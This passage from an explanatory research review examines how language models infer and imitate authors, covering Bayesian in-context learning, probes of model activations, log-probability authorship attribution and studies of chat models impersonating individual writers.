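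With coin tosses, most of the models passed when they generated 25 tosses, but failures were more common when they generated 100. GPT-3, which had no instruction training, did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4, so post-training may have worsened the results. Most models also failed with numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with short statements about patients' symptoms and diseases.

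Small mistakes could account for some of the failures over long sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short sequences and large violations.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When the researchers began the list with five answers the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared. Some of the early drift may therefore come from the unusual format rather than from a lasting inability to keep beliefs consistent. But this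 stability is only weak evidence of Bayesian updating, because average probabilities can be stable even when individual updates are wrong.

Word order matters in prose, so the test in its original form doesn't apply to a page of text. But a similar requirement applies to authors. If a model assigns a 10% probability to the author being a lawyer after the opening sentence about the dog in the garden, that probability should stay at 10% on average across the model's own continuations. Some continuations will turn into legal briefs and others will rule a lawyer out. If the average rose steadily, the model would be raising the probability of a lawyer based on text it had generated itself.

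### The cost of order and format

When Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the same four examples on GINC, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. Exact Bayesian inference would also produce some order effects on GINC, since each hidden state depends on the one before, but probably not such large ones. In some settings, a few examples gave worse results than none, apparently because the unfamiliar format interfered with the model's predictions.

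Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models break the martingale property and measure how much this harms their predictions as the extra loss, in bits, compared with a Bayesian predictor. On average, the extra loss for one order of the examples is the extra loss after averaging the model's predictions over all orders, plus a penalty for using only one order. The penalty is zero only if order doesn't affect the model's predictions.

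They tested two Qwen2.5 models on sequences of 256 random symbols, after adjusting the models' predictions slightly so that no symbol had a probability near zero. With two possible symbols, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter one. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the symbols' observed frequencies, especially when the sequence was short.

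These errors are small for predicting random symbols but might not be for identifying authors. In the example with a million writers, each word favoured the true writer over a rival by only 0.05 bits. An error of 0.02 bits would hardly affect the choice between a lawyer and a child, but it could hide much of the difference between two lawyers. Prose is too different from random symbols for the figures to apply directly. But a model could be nearly Bayesian by this measure and still need much more text than a perfect reasoner to tell similar authors apart.

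### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied how a model handles tasks absent from its training. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The model received up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output. To get the output, each input was multiplied by the matching hidden number, and the products were added together with random noise. The model then had to predict the output for a new set of inputs.

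The researchers compared small transformers with two ideal predictors. One is limited to the lists that appeared in training and is the best possible predictor for those lists. The other, ridge regression, allows for any list and is the Bayesian answer if the hidden numbers are drawn from a bell curve.

With up to about 64 training tasks, a transformer behaved like a predictor whose prior contains only those tasks, so it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The turning point came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks made the transformer rely on them more, but above it, more training brought it closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues call this move towards ridge regression non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the tasks in the training data.

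This is encouraging for imitating unknown authors. A reasoner with a fixed list of authors settles on the nearest one, but a model trained on enough different authors might learn how style varies in general and fit a new combination of habits. The web has far more than 32,768 authors. However, the turning point rose from roughly 16,000 tasks to 65,000 when the hidden lists grew from 8 numbers to 32. Nobody knows how many numbers it would take to describe a writing style.

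Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) reply in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that both kinds of behaviour are Bayesian, but with different priors. One of their experiments uses urns of coloured balls. An urn is like a writer who draws each word at random, with fixed probabilities. A "memorizing" predictor calculates which of the training urns the balls probably came from, while a "generalizing" predictor allows for any urn and estimates its contents from the balls drawn so far.

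In their theory, a model's prediction is a weighted average of the two. The log-odds of the memorizing predictor against the generalizing one are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training data, and ΔKᵝ is the penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers fit α, β and γ to the model's behaviour. More training favours memorizing, but more varied tasks favour generalizing because a longer list of urns makes the memorizing predictor more complex.

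With only these three numbers fitted for each type of task, the theory closely predicted the transformers' outputs, including under training conditions not used for fitting. For regression, it explained 97% of the variation. However, two predictors were enough to account for nearly all the behaviour in these experiments, and a model of human writers would presumably need many more. The test sequences also came from the training tasks.

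Wurgaft and colleagues therefore ask under which assumptions a model is Bayesian. Their reply works because they stated those assumptions and tested them. If researchers could choose any prior after seeing the results, they could describe almost any behaviour as Bayesian.

Applied to authors, the theory suggests a model could recognise a prolific columnist as a known individual but treat an unknown writer as a new mixture of habits.

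### Explicit reasoning about probabilities

A model can also apply Bayes' rule as an explicit calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave five post-trained models the prior probabilities of eight invented types of protein, the rules linking the types to laboratory results, and then the results. Without written reasoning, none of the models gave accurate posteriors. The newer ones often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With written reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answers.

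A base model doesn't write out such a calculation when it continues a page, so the results without reasoning are probably the better guide to its behaviour. They are still only indirect evidence, because predicting the next word of an essay uses patterns learned throughout training, while stating the probabilities of eight invented proteins is an unfamiliar task.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured how closely models' belief changes during games matched those that Bayes' rule predicts. The match worsened as the games went on, both for beliefs the models stated and for beliefs the researchers read from the models' internal activity. The changes also became smaller. If models update the same way when reading prose, the tenth page by an author would do less than it should to correct a mistaken first impression.

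### Training with source labels

Training data can also affect how well a model infers the source of a short text. Some developers put a label, such as a web address, at the start of each training document. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), using these labels and removing them near the end can make training up to 33% faster. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only detailed labels help, and that a model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched one trained the ordinary way on 100 billion.

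In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a disadvantage of adding metadata labels to training data. They generated artificial sequences from 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half of the training sequences began with labels revealing some or all of these choices, and the other half had no labels. They then gave the models the beginning of an unlabelled sequence and measured how often the models completed it grammatically.

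| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Five tokens were enough for the model trained without labels, but the models trained on detailed labels almost always failed with so few. With 25 tokens or more, they did about as well as the model trained without labels, or slightly better. Probes of the models' internal activity could barely detect the grammar in the models trained on detailed labels when prompts were short, but with 50 to 100 tokens most of the difference between the models disappeared.

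Training with labels would not harm a perfect reasoner in this way, because labels don't change what an unlabelled sequence reveals about its grammar. The networks apparently came to depend on the labels, even though half of their training sequences had none. Average loss on unlabelled text was about the same for all the models, so the problem didn't show up in the usual measure of training progress.

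*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found something similar in language models trained on real text. Training with web addresses improved results when the prompt contained five examples, but not when it contained none.

Many web pages have a byline, which labels their source. A base model trained on many signed articles may rely on the byline and make less use of the first few sentences of an unsigned article. If so, the number of words it needs to identify the author would depend on how often bylines appeared in its training data, as well as on how distinctive the author is. None of these studies tested bylines.

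### Predictions and descriptions

Experiments have supported some predictions of the Bayesian account and contradicted others. Xie and colleagues' theory implies that models learn to learn from examples only if their training documents have varying hidden concepts, and the GINC control experiments support this. The theory also correctly predicts that longer examples help. The prediction that invented evidence should leave beliefs unchanged on average has failed for several large models. The prediction that models can handle only tasks from their training data has also failed, at least when the training is varied enough.

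The priors and efficiency coefficients that Arora and colleagues fitted to large models mainly describe how quickly a behaviour appears as examples accumulate, and they allow comparisons between two versions of a model. But other formulas fit the same curves equally well, so the fitted values don't show that the model contains a prior or multiplies it by a likelihood. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can still help to explain a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, and that the differences between the two are informative.

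Bayes' rule also makes a prediction about authors that needs no fitted parameters. If putting Trollope's name before a page makes the page 1,000 times as probable, then reading the page should make Trollope's name 1,000 times as probable. Researchers could measure both factors in a base model by placing the byline first in one test and last in the other. They would have to correct for the different kinds of writing in which bylines appear at the top and at the bottom of a page. Any large difference that remained would show that the model was using evidence about the author in one direction but not the other.

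## Can the model's estimate of the writer be read from its probabilities and activations?

A byline test works only for writers whose names the model has learned. For anyone else, a researcher can replace the byline with a sample of the person's writing and check whether the model then assigns a higher probability to another text by the same person. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Both methods can detect an estimate of the writer that the model never states in its output, but with either one, a researcher can mistake signs of a text's subject for signs of its author.

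### Comparing probabilities with and without a sample

Let u be a text by an unknown writer and t a sample of someone's known writing. The sample improves the prediction of u by

$$\log_2 p(u\mid t)-\log_2 p(u)$$

bits. The second term is the same for every candidate, so if the candidates are equally likely beforehand, the best guess is the one whose sample makes u most probable. This assumes that the sample identifies its author. After a short sample that could be by hundreds of people, even a perfect reasoner would have to average over all of them.

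Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, tested the method on film reviews and blog posts. In each of 100 tests, they picked ten authors at random and took one text from each. They gave the model one author's text, then the sentence "Here is the text from the same author:", and measured the probability it assigned to the disputed text.

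In the worked example, a review of about 320 words has a natural log-probability of −958.41 after one reviewer's sample and −964.51 after another's. The difference is 8.8 bits, or odds of about 450 to 1 in favor of the first reviewer. This is less than 1% of the nearly 1,400 bits needed to encode the whole review. It is about 0.03 bits per word, a little below the 0.05 we assumed for a perfect reasoner, though an example chosen to illustrate a method may not be typical.

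The base version of Llama 3 70B picked the right author for 85% of film reviews and 82% of blog posts. With 50 candidates instead of ten, it was right for 76% of the reviews. Hu and colleagues also compared four base models with their chat versions on both datasets, and the base model was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 9 percentage points on average. Asking the chat version of Llama 3 70B who wrote a film review gave 31% accuracy, while using its probabilities gave 79%.

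When Hu and colleagues left out the sentence about the same author, accuracy on the reviews fell from 85% to 70%. Texts by different people often follow one another on a web page, so a base model given two reviews in a row has to assign some probability to a change of writer. A separate writing sample may therefore affect the model's predictions less than the same number of words from earlier in the same text.

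### Separating style from subject

A blogger who always writes about knitting is easy to match by subject alone. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* reduces the influence of subject by giving the model the content in advance. A chat model first rewrites every text in a neutral style. A base model then receives the neutral and original versions of a candidate's text, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text. The score is the average log-probability per token that the base model assigns to the original version of the disputed text. The neutral version reveals what the text is about, so the candidate's sample should help mainly through its style.

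The researchers tested this on company emails and three collections of fiction, with a closed list of candidates.

| Model | Emails, 2011 | Fiction, 2012 | Fan fiction, 2018 | Fan fiction, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 24% | 33% | 46% | 70% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 23% | 44% | 52% | 72% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 24% | 61% | 63% | 84% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 21% | 71% | 70% | 89% |
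| STAR, a network trained to recognise authors | 18% | 57% | 63% | 76% |

On fiction, the larger model of each family did much better than the smaller one. The texts were the same for every model, so the larger models extracted more evidence from them. Size made no difference for the emails, perhaps because that collection contains many errors.

Deciding whether two texts share an author is harder this way, because some texts are more predictable than others, whoever wrote the sample. The researchers therefore subtracted the score the disputed text gets with no sample. They found that the sample helped most with the first few tokens of the disputed text, and that its benefit then fell and levelled off. A perfect reasoner would show a similar pattern, because the opening of a text reveals its style, so the sample adds less after that.

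But some of the early benefit probably comes from seeing the format of the task, which anyone's sample would show. Subtracting the scores from other people's samples adjusts for this. With a 24-billion-parameter model, this adjustment raised the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches, from 70% to 75%. On the hardest sets of Reddit posts, where topic gives little help, the score was only 68–69%.

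### What a probe can show

Probabilities show the effect of a sample on the model's predictions. To see what the model has inferred from a single text, researchers can train a linear probe on its activations. For a trait with two values, such as native or non-native speaker, the probe calculates

$$p(\text{trait}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where h is the list of activations at one layer and one token. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b from labelled texts, and leaves the language model unchanged.

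The text's wording may give the trait away, as it did in the chatbot conversations where a simple word classifier matched the probes. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore recommends comparing a probe's score with a floor, the best score from simple features of the text, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full text:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

If the floor is 60%, the ceiling 90% and the probe 75% accurate, U is one half.

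The ceiling matters when comparing short texts with long ones. In one experiment in *How High Is 0.6?*, small transformers had to combine the results of several simulated studies, and a probe estimated a hidden quantity they needed for this. When the data became noisier, the probe's R², the share of variation it explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. U went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the network was still capturing about the same share of the available information. Similarly, a probe may do badly after 25 words of prose only because 25 words contain little information about the writer.

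Testing a probe on text unlike its training data can lower the accuracy that a classifier can reach from wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* gives the example of probes for whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier that used only the wording did no better than chance.

A linear probe can score poorly even when the activations contain the information. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a language model's estimates of a hidden average and spread lie along curved surfaces in its activations. One linear probe could fit only part of such a surface, so covering it required a collection of probes.

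### Belief states in transformers

In the garden example, the word "He" lowered the probability that the writer was a forum commenter from 70% to 41% and a lawyer from 10% to 1%, and raised the probability that the writer was a child from 20% to 58%. A set of probabilities like this is called a belief state. We can draw it as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one of the three writers.

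Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such points in the activations of small transformers. They trained the transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, like those in Xie and colleagues' theory. If the row of numbers η is the current belief state, then after token x it becomes

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

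The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of producing x while moving from each state to each other state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. A text with the same author throughout is the special case in which the hidden state never changes.

For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the transformer's 64 activations reproduced that fractal. When the researchers shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the sequences, the map put every point near the centre.

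A second process had belief states that gave the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the belief states (R² of 0.95), and matched the differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² of 0.31). Retaining this kind of distinction would help a model track a writer, because a lawyer and a child both write "States" after "United" but differ in what they write on the rest of the page.

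*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found belief states in six language models that had no special training for the task. Each language model was given strings of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q ...", generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them invented for the study. Late in the strings, the best probes recovered the belief state from the activations with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the belief state in the activations with an unrelated one made the models' predictions much worse, which is evidence that the models use it.

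However, the models needed a lot of context. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens before levelling off, and near the start, probes recovered only a blurred version of the belief states. A model reading these strings has to learn both how an unfamiliar process works and which state the process is in. A new human writer uses a familiar language and has many familiar habits, so a model should need far fewer tokens of prose.

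*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used training text that was closer to prose. A small base model wrote ordinary-looking documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, which slightly changed its choice of words. About every 20 tokens, the direction switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on 400,000 of these documents, with no information about the directions.

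A probe on the new model identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for a perfect observer who knew exactly how each direction affected the text. A model trained on similar documents without the pushes did much worse than the new model at matching the perfect observer's probabilities.

Jerpelea estimated that each token provided 0.05 to 0.1 nats (0.07 to 0.14 bits) of evidence about the direction. Over 20 tokens, that is 1.4 to 2.9 bits, and about 3 bits are needed to raise one of eight equally likely directions to even odds. A page of real text usually has the same writer throughout, so more evidence can accumulate. But Jerpelea's model had only eight possibilities to distinguish and saw all of them throughout its training, whereas a base model may have seen very little of a particular author.

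### Chess players and chatbot users

Online chess games can be used to test this on real human behaviour because they come with the players' ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers on 16 million games written as text, without the ratings. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating a player's skill should help a model predict their next move.

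A linear probe on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on an untrained network with random weights, presumably because random calculations still preserve some information about the moves. Probes estimating the exact rating had an average error of 150 points on the trained model and 215 on the untrained one. Adding a direction for high or low skill to the model's activations changed how well it played, so the model seems to use its estimate.

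Karvonen tested the probes only between turns 25 and 35, because skill is hard to judge early in a game. The study therefore shows that a few dozen moves are enough for a rough estimate, but not how the estimate develops. The opening may also strongly affect the skill level the model imitates. The larger model won 70% of its games against a chess program on its weakest setting, but only 17% when the games began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the model treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and imitated weak play. The unfamiliar positions may also have made the games harder.

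Probes can track a chatbot's estimate of its user in the same way. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a display of a post-trained Llama 2 model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class during a conversation. Each estimate began as "unknown" and changed as the user wrote more. The probes were 94–98% accurate on invented conversations that averaged 7.5 turns, but Chen and colleagues didn't report accuracy after each turn.

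To get these estimates, Chen and colleagues added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and read the activations at the end. The added words may have led the model to compute an estimate it would not otherwise have made. They also trained probes on the user's last message without the added words. These probes were slightly less accurate, at 91–96%, but their directions were more effective at changing the model's answers. The most accurate probe may therefore not be the best guide to what affects the model's writing.

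*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) measured probe accuracy throughout conversations that began with users stating their age, gender or social class. For Llama, accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. For another model, OLMo, accuracy on age had fallen to 67% by the end. More text can therefore weaken an estimate if the early words contained most of the evidence. Similarly, a byline at the top of a long article might influence the model's estimate of the writer less as the article continues.

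### How surprise falls as a persona becomes clear

If a prompt sets up one persona and the text that follows is by another, the model's surprise (the negative log-probability of each token that appears) should fall as the model detects the change. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a post-trained model. G. had the model play a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and asked each character a question about looking at the stars. G. then fed each answer back to the model, once with the original role in the instructions and once with the instruction to be a helpful assistant.

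Over roughly the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high with the assistant instruction as with the right role. By token 80, the difference was much smaller.

G. plotted the average surprise over all the tokens so far, which responds slowly to a change. Suppose the wrong instruction added 2 bits of surprise per token for 20 tokens and nothing afterwards. At token 80 the average would still be half a bit too high, so the model may have adjusted well before then. The test also covered just three very distinctive personas answering one question. Once some pirate slang is in the context, a model may predict more of it simply by repeating recent words. G. suggests that the model's probability shifts from the assistant to the role as it processes more text, but calls this speculative.

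In the main experiment, which tested self-recognition, the model wrote one-sentence news summaries in 22 roles and was then asked, with no role, whether it had written each one. In a smaller set of ten roles, the average probability of answering "Me" ranged from 0.89 for the librarian's summaries to 0.05 for the pirate's. This probability tended to be lower when the model's uncertainty about the next token in a role's summaries was higher without the role than with it (a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 roles). The model also had low uncertainty on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence but correctly answered that it hadn't written them, so low uncertainty alone wasn't enough to produce a "Me" answer.

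When the model judged the summaries while playing a distinctive role, its answers were instead best explained by how much easier a summary was to predict in that role than as the assistant, whoever had written it. G. also tried 22 other personas as the point of comparison, and the assistant was among the three best choices for seven of the eight most distinctive roles. Post-training may give a model a standard persona against which it compares others. A base model has no such standard, so its surprise might fall at a different rate.

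### Gwern's proposal

Gwern proposes measuring a model's knowledge of an author with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. One feature might be active when the text mentions San Francisco, and another when the writer is using a phone. A researcher would run several texts by one author on different topics through the model and keep the features that stay active in all of them, which Gwern calls the author's persona. The researcher would then shorten the texts to find how much writing the model needs to infer a trait such as the author's age to a given accuracy.

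Gwern also suggests comparing answers that one person wrote to the same question on different days. The differences between them would show how much of a single text reflects the day it was written rather than who wrote it.

A researcher could measure how much these inferences help prediction by forcing the model to use one author's persona while it reads another author's text, then measuring the extra loss. Gwern's example figure of about 0.01 bits per character is a guess. This test would also tend to exaggerate the value of knowing the author, because a model that doesn't know the author can average over many candidates, which usually gives a lower loss than being certain of the wrong one.

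No one appears to have carried out the full proposal. For base models, the closest result to the proposed curve is the rise in AuthBench scores with text length, but Huang and colleagues used different documents at each length.

### A measurement on an open base model

A reader with an open base model could run a simpler test by cutting the same texts at several lengths. The test needs a few hundred authors with a known trait, such as their native language, and two texts by each author, on different subjects and at least 800 words long.

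To build the probe, a researcher can cut one text by each author after 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words and save the activations at the last token. Each length needs a separate probe, because activations also change with position. The test should use authors and subjects absent from the training data, so that the probe can't succeed by matching people to their favourite topics. A classifier that uses only the words and letter sequences in the same shortened texts provides the baseline.

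Measuring next-token loss takes more care. The words after the 25th may be harder to predict than those after the 400th, whoever wrote them, so the passage to be predicted must stay the same at every length. Take about 50 words from each author's second text, and put n words from the first text before them. Then replace those n words with n words by someone else on the same subject. If the passage v has m words, the benefit of having the right author's sample is

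$$G(n)=\frac{1}{m}\Big[\log_2 p(v\mid n\text{ words, same author})-\log_2 p(v\mid n\text{ words, other author})\Big]$$

bits per word. The passage has to be short because it reveals its own style as the model reads. Both samples need the same sentence before the passage, since Hu and colleagues found that such a sentence affects the result. A third run with no sample would show how much of G comes from the right author's help and how much from the other author's interference.

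Memorisation is a risk with any published text. A model that recognises a page of *The Ambassadors* may recall the next sentence without inferring anything about Henry James's style. The texts should therefore be private or newer than the model's training data. They should also be free of AI-written passages, with names, signatures and website headings removed. Comparing authors who published a lot before the training cutoff with authors who had published nothing by then would show how much the model relies on already knowing a writer.

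Suppose G is 0.01 bits per word with a 25-word sample, 0.03 with 200 words, and 0.04 with both 400 and 800. The model would then have learned most of what it can use about the author within about 400 words. The actual curve may not level off this clearly. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) found that when training data come from very many sources, loss falls along a power law as context grows, with no clear point where the model finishes identifying the source.

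The probe and the loss could also lead to different conclusions. If the probe beats its floor at 50 words while G is still near zero, the model's activations contain information about the writer that hardly affects its predictions of the next words. If G keeps rising after the probe has levelled off, the model is picking up habits of the writer that the chosen trait doesn't cover.

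## Does recognising a writer mean writing like that writer?

A sample of someone's prose can help a model predict that person's next words even if the model can't write a page that would pass as theirs. In several studies from 2026, chat models tried to imitate ordinary people from a few samples, and authorship software often scored the imitations as less similar to the person's writing than a stranger's writing would be. Base models may do better, but no one seems to have directly measured how closely they match an individual's style after prompts of different lengths.

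### Why imitation is harder

A model can recognise a writer from a single giveaway, but to imitate the writer it has to reproduce many habits at about the right rate. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes a human impersonator, Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists saw that his served a different grammatical function from hers.

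Small errors add up over a long text. Suppose an imitation differs from the real author's writing by an average of 0.02 bits a word. After 500 words, a perfect reader who knew both styles would have 10 bits of evidence that the text was an imitation, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. A 50-word message with the same error rate would provide only one bit, so it could easily pass as the author's.

### Ceilings and floors

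Several of the 2026 studies score imitations with LUAR, a neural network trained on Reddit posts to give similar embeddings to texts by the same person. The score is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. General-purpose embeddings are less suitable. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that they separate authors only weakly to moderately, and *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) reports similarly limited sensitivity to style with three literary authors.

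A similarity of 0.5 means little without something to compare it with. The ceiling is the average similarity between real texts by the same person, and the floor is the average between real texts by different people. A perfect imitation should score near the ceiling.

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, Sawant (2026) measured both recognition and imitation for 50 bloggers. The chat model Qwen 3 32B wrote five posts for each blogger with each of four methods, 1,000 posts in total. Each prompt included a neutral summary of a real post to set the topic. A different chat model checked each generated post for five of the blogger's traits and judged whether the blogger could have written it.

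| What the writing model received | LUAR similarity | Traits found by the judge | Judged same author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.484 | 38% | 22% |
| Summary and five of the blogger's posts | 0.508 | 43% | 31% |
| Summary and a description of the blogger's style | 0.502 | 54% | 29% |
| Summary, the blogger's posts, posts by others to avoid, and style statistics | 0.494 | 45% | 36% |
| *Real posts by the blogger (ceiling)* | 0.756 | 43% | 30% |
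| *Real posts by other bloggers (floor)* | 0.626 | 39% | 7% |

Every method scored below the floor, and even the best was nearly as far below it as the ceiling is above it. Uncertainty about the blogger's style can't explain this, because a model that imitated randomly chosen human bloggers would score about 0.626.

The most likely explanation is that the model adds its own style to everything it writes, so its imitations of different bloggers could be distinguishable from one another without closely matching the bloggers' own writing. When Sawant compared Qwen's generated posts with one another, LUAR scored pairs with the same target higher than pairs with different targets 92% of the time. Some of that may come from subject matter, since the summaries came from each blogger's own posts. But when Sawant compared the generated posts with real ones, they scored higher against their target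 than against the wrong blogger only 63% of the time.

The judge's results show why a ceiling is necessary. The judge found more of a blogger's traits in posts written from a style description than in the blogger's own posts, probably because a language model had picked out the traits in both cases. It also attributed only 30% of the real posts to the blogger. Anyone using this judge as the only measure would have concluded that the style description was a clear success.

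Sawant's *PERSONALBENCH* (2026) reports the same experiment in more detail, so it isn't an independent confirmation. It adds that when LUAR compared single posts, the scores (0.345 to 0.368) were also below the floor (0.398).

### Other models and other tests

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* tested whether six chat models could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. The models received three reviews by each reviewer, about 2,100 words, and then had to write a review of a different kind of product. The researchers also used LUAR to measure similarity. They counted an imitation as successful if it was closer to the reviewer's own texts than the threshold that best separated pairs of real texts by the same person from pairs by different people.

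Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Only Gemini's reviews were, on average, closer to the target's than a stranger's would be. These models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its 200 reviews from the simpler prompt contained 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly. When the researchers compared two sets of each person's real reviews, they found only 58 exact matches. A second prompt told the models not to copy, but Gemini's reviews still had 690. A model can therefore get a high similarity score without having learned how the person would write a new sentence.

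Both studies depend on LUAR, which might be unreliable on machine-written text. Zeng and Nini used six verification methods, three of them without neural networks. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite one text in the style of many people, and repeated this for emails, text messages and tweets. They tried four kinds of prompt, ranging from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on them. Most verdicts were that the imitation was not by the person being imitated, and no prompt was consistently better than the others. One neural method, AdHominem, often gave no clear verdict.

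Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. For emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations. The rate for n-gram tracing, one of the three methods without neural networks, was 40% higher, so the effect isn't limited to neural networks.

Zeng and Nini found a partial explanation in GPT-4o's vocabulary, which was more varied and less repetitive than that of the people it was imitating. People reuse favourite words and phrases, so a model that keeps choosing new ones loses part of their style.

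Human readers are probably easier to fool, since few of them keep track of how often someone repeats a phrase, but knowing the writer well helps them spot an imitation. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) summarises a study called IMPersona, in which people chatted with models posing as someone they knew. How often a participant normally texted that person was one of the best predictors of whether the participant would notice.

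### How much do more samples help?

*Catch Me If You Can?* tested how well models imitate 400 everyday authors when given only a summary and when also given samples of the author's writing. The table shows the share of Gemini 2.0 Flash's texts for which an attribution model's top five guesses included the target author.

| Kind of text | No samples | Five samples | The author's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
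| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blog posts | 20% | 44% | 96% |

Five samples helped considerably with emails, forum posts and blogs. For news, the subject alone was nearly enough because each journalist tends to cover particular topics, so the 92% there is weak evidence about style.

The researchers then varied the number of samples from two to ten, and the scores hardly changed. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, tested up to 20 excerpts per author on paper titles, news headlines and tweets, and performance peaked at five. They suggest that more excerpts may add no useful information about style, or may make the input longer than their 8-billion-parameter models handle well. The texts are very short, and the score counts words shared with the author's real text, so it measures content as well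 as style.

The choice of samples can matter more than their number. When the samples in *Catch Me If You Can?* covered the same topic as the target text, the share of emails for which the right author ranked in the top five fell from 69% to 36%. The researchers think a narrow selection hides how the author's style varies. In the study of Amazon reviewers, imitations were closer for people whose own reviews were more alike, but having an unusual style made no reliable difference.

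Training a model on an author's texts can make it imitate the author more closely than putting samples in the prompt does. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each author's texts, and its average word-overlap score was 0.32, compared with 0.27 when the prompt contained five excerpts. Training used up to 50 texts per author, so part of the gain may come from the larger number of texts. IMPersona also found that training worked better than samples in the prompt.

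### How much of the gap comes from post-training?

All the imitations described so far came from chat models, which have a standard style. Sawant also tested GLM-4, a chat model from another developer. Its texts and Qwen's had an average similarity of 0.753, almost the same as the similarity between two sets of real posts by one blogger. Similar post-training could explain why the two models write alike, but so could similar web data.

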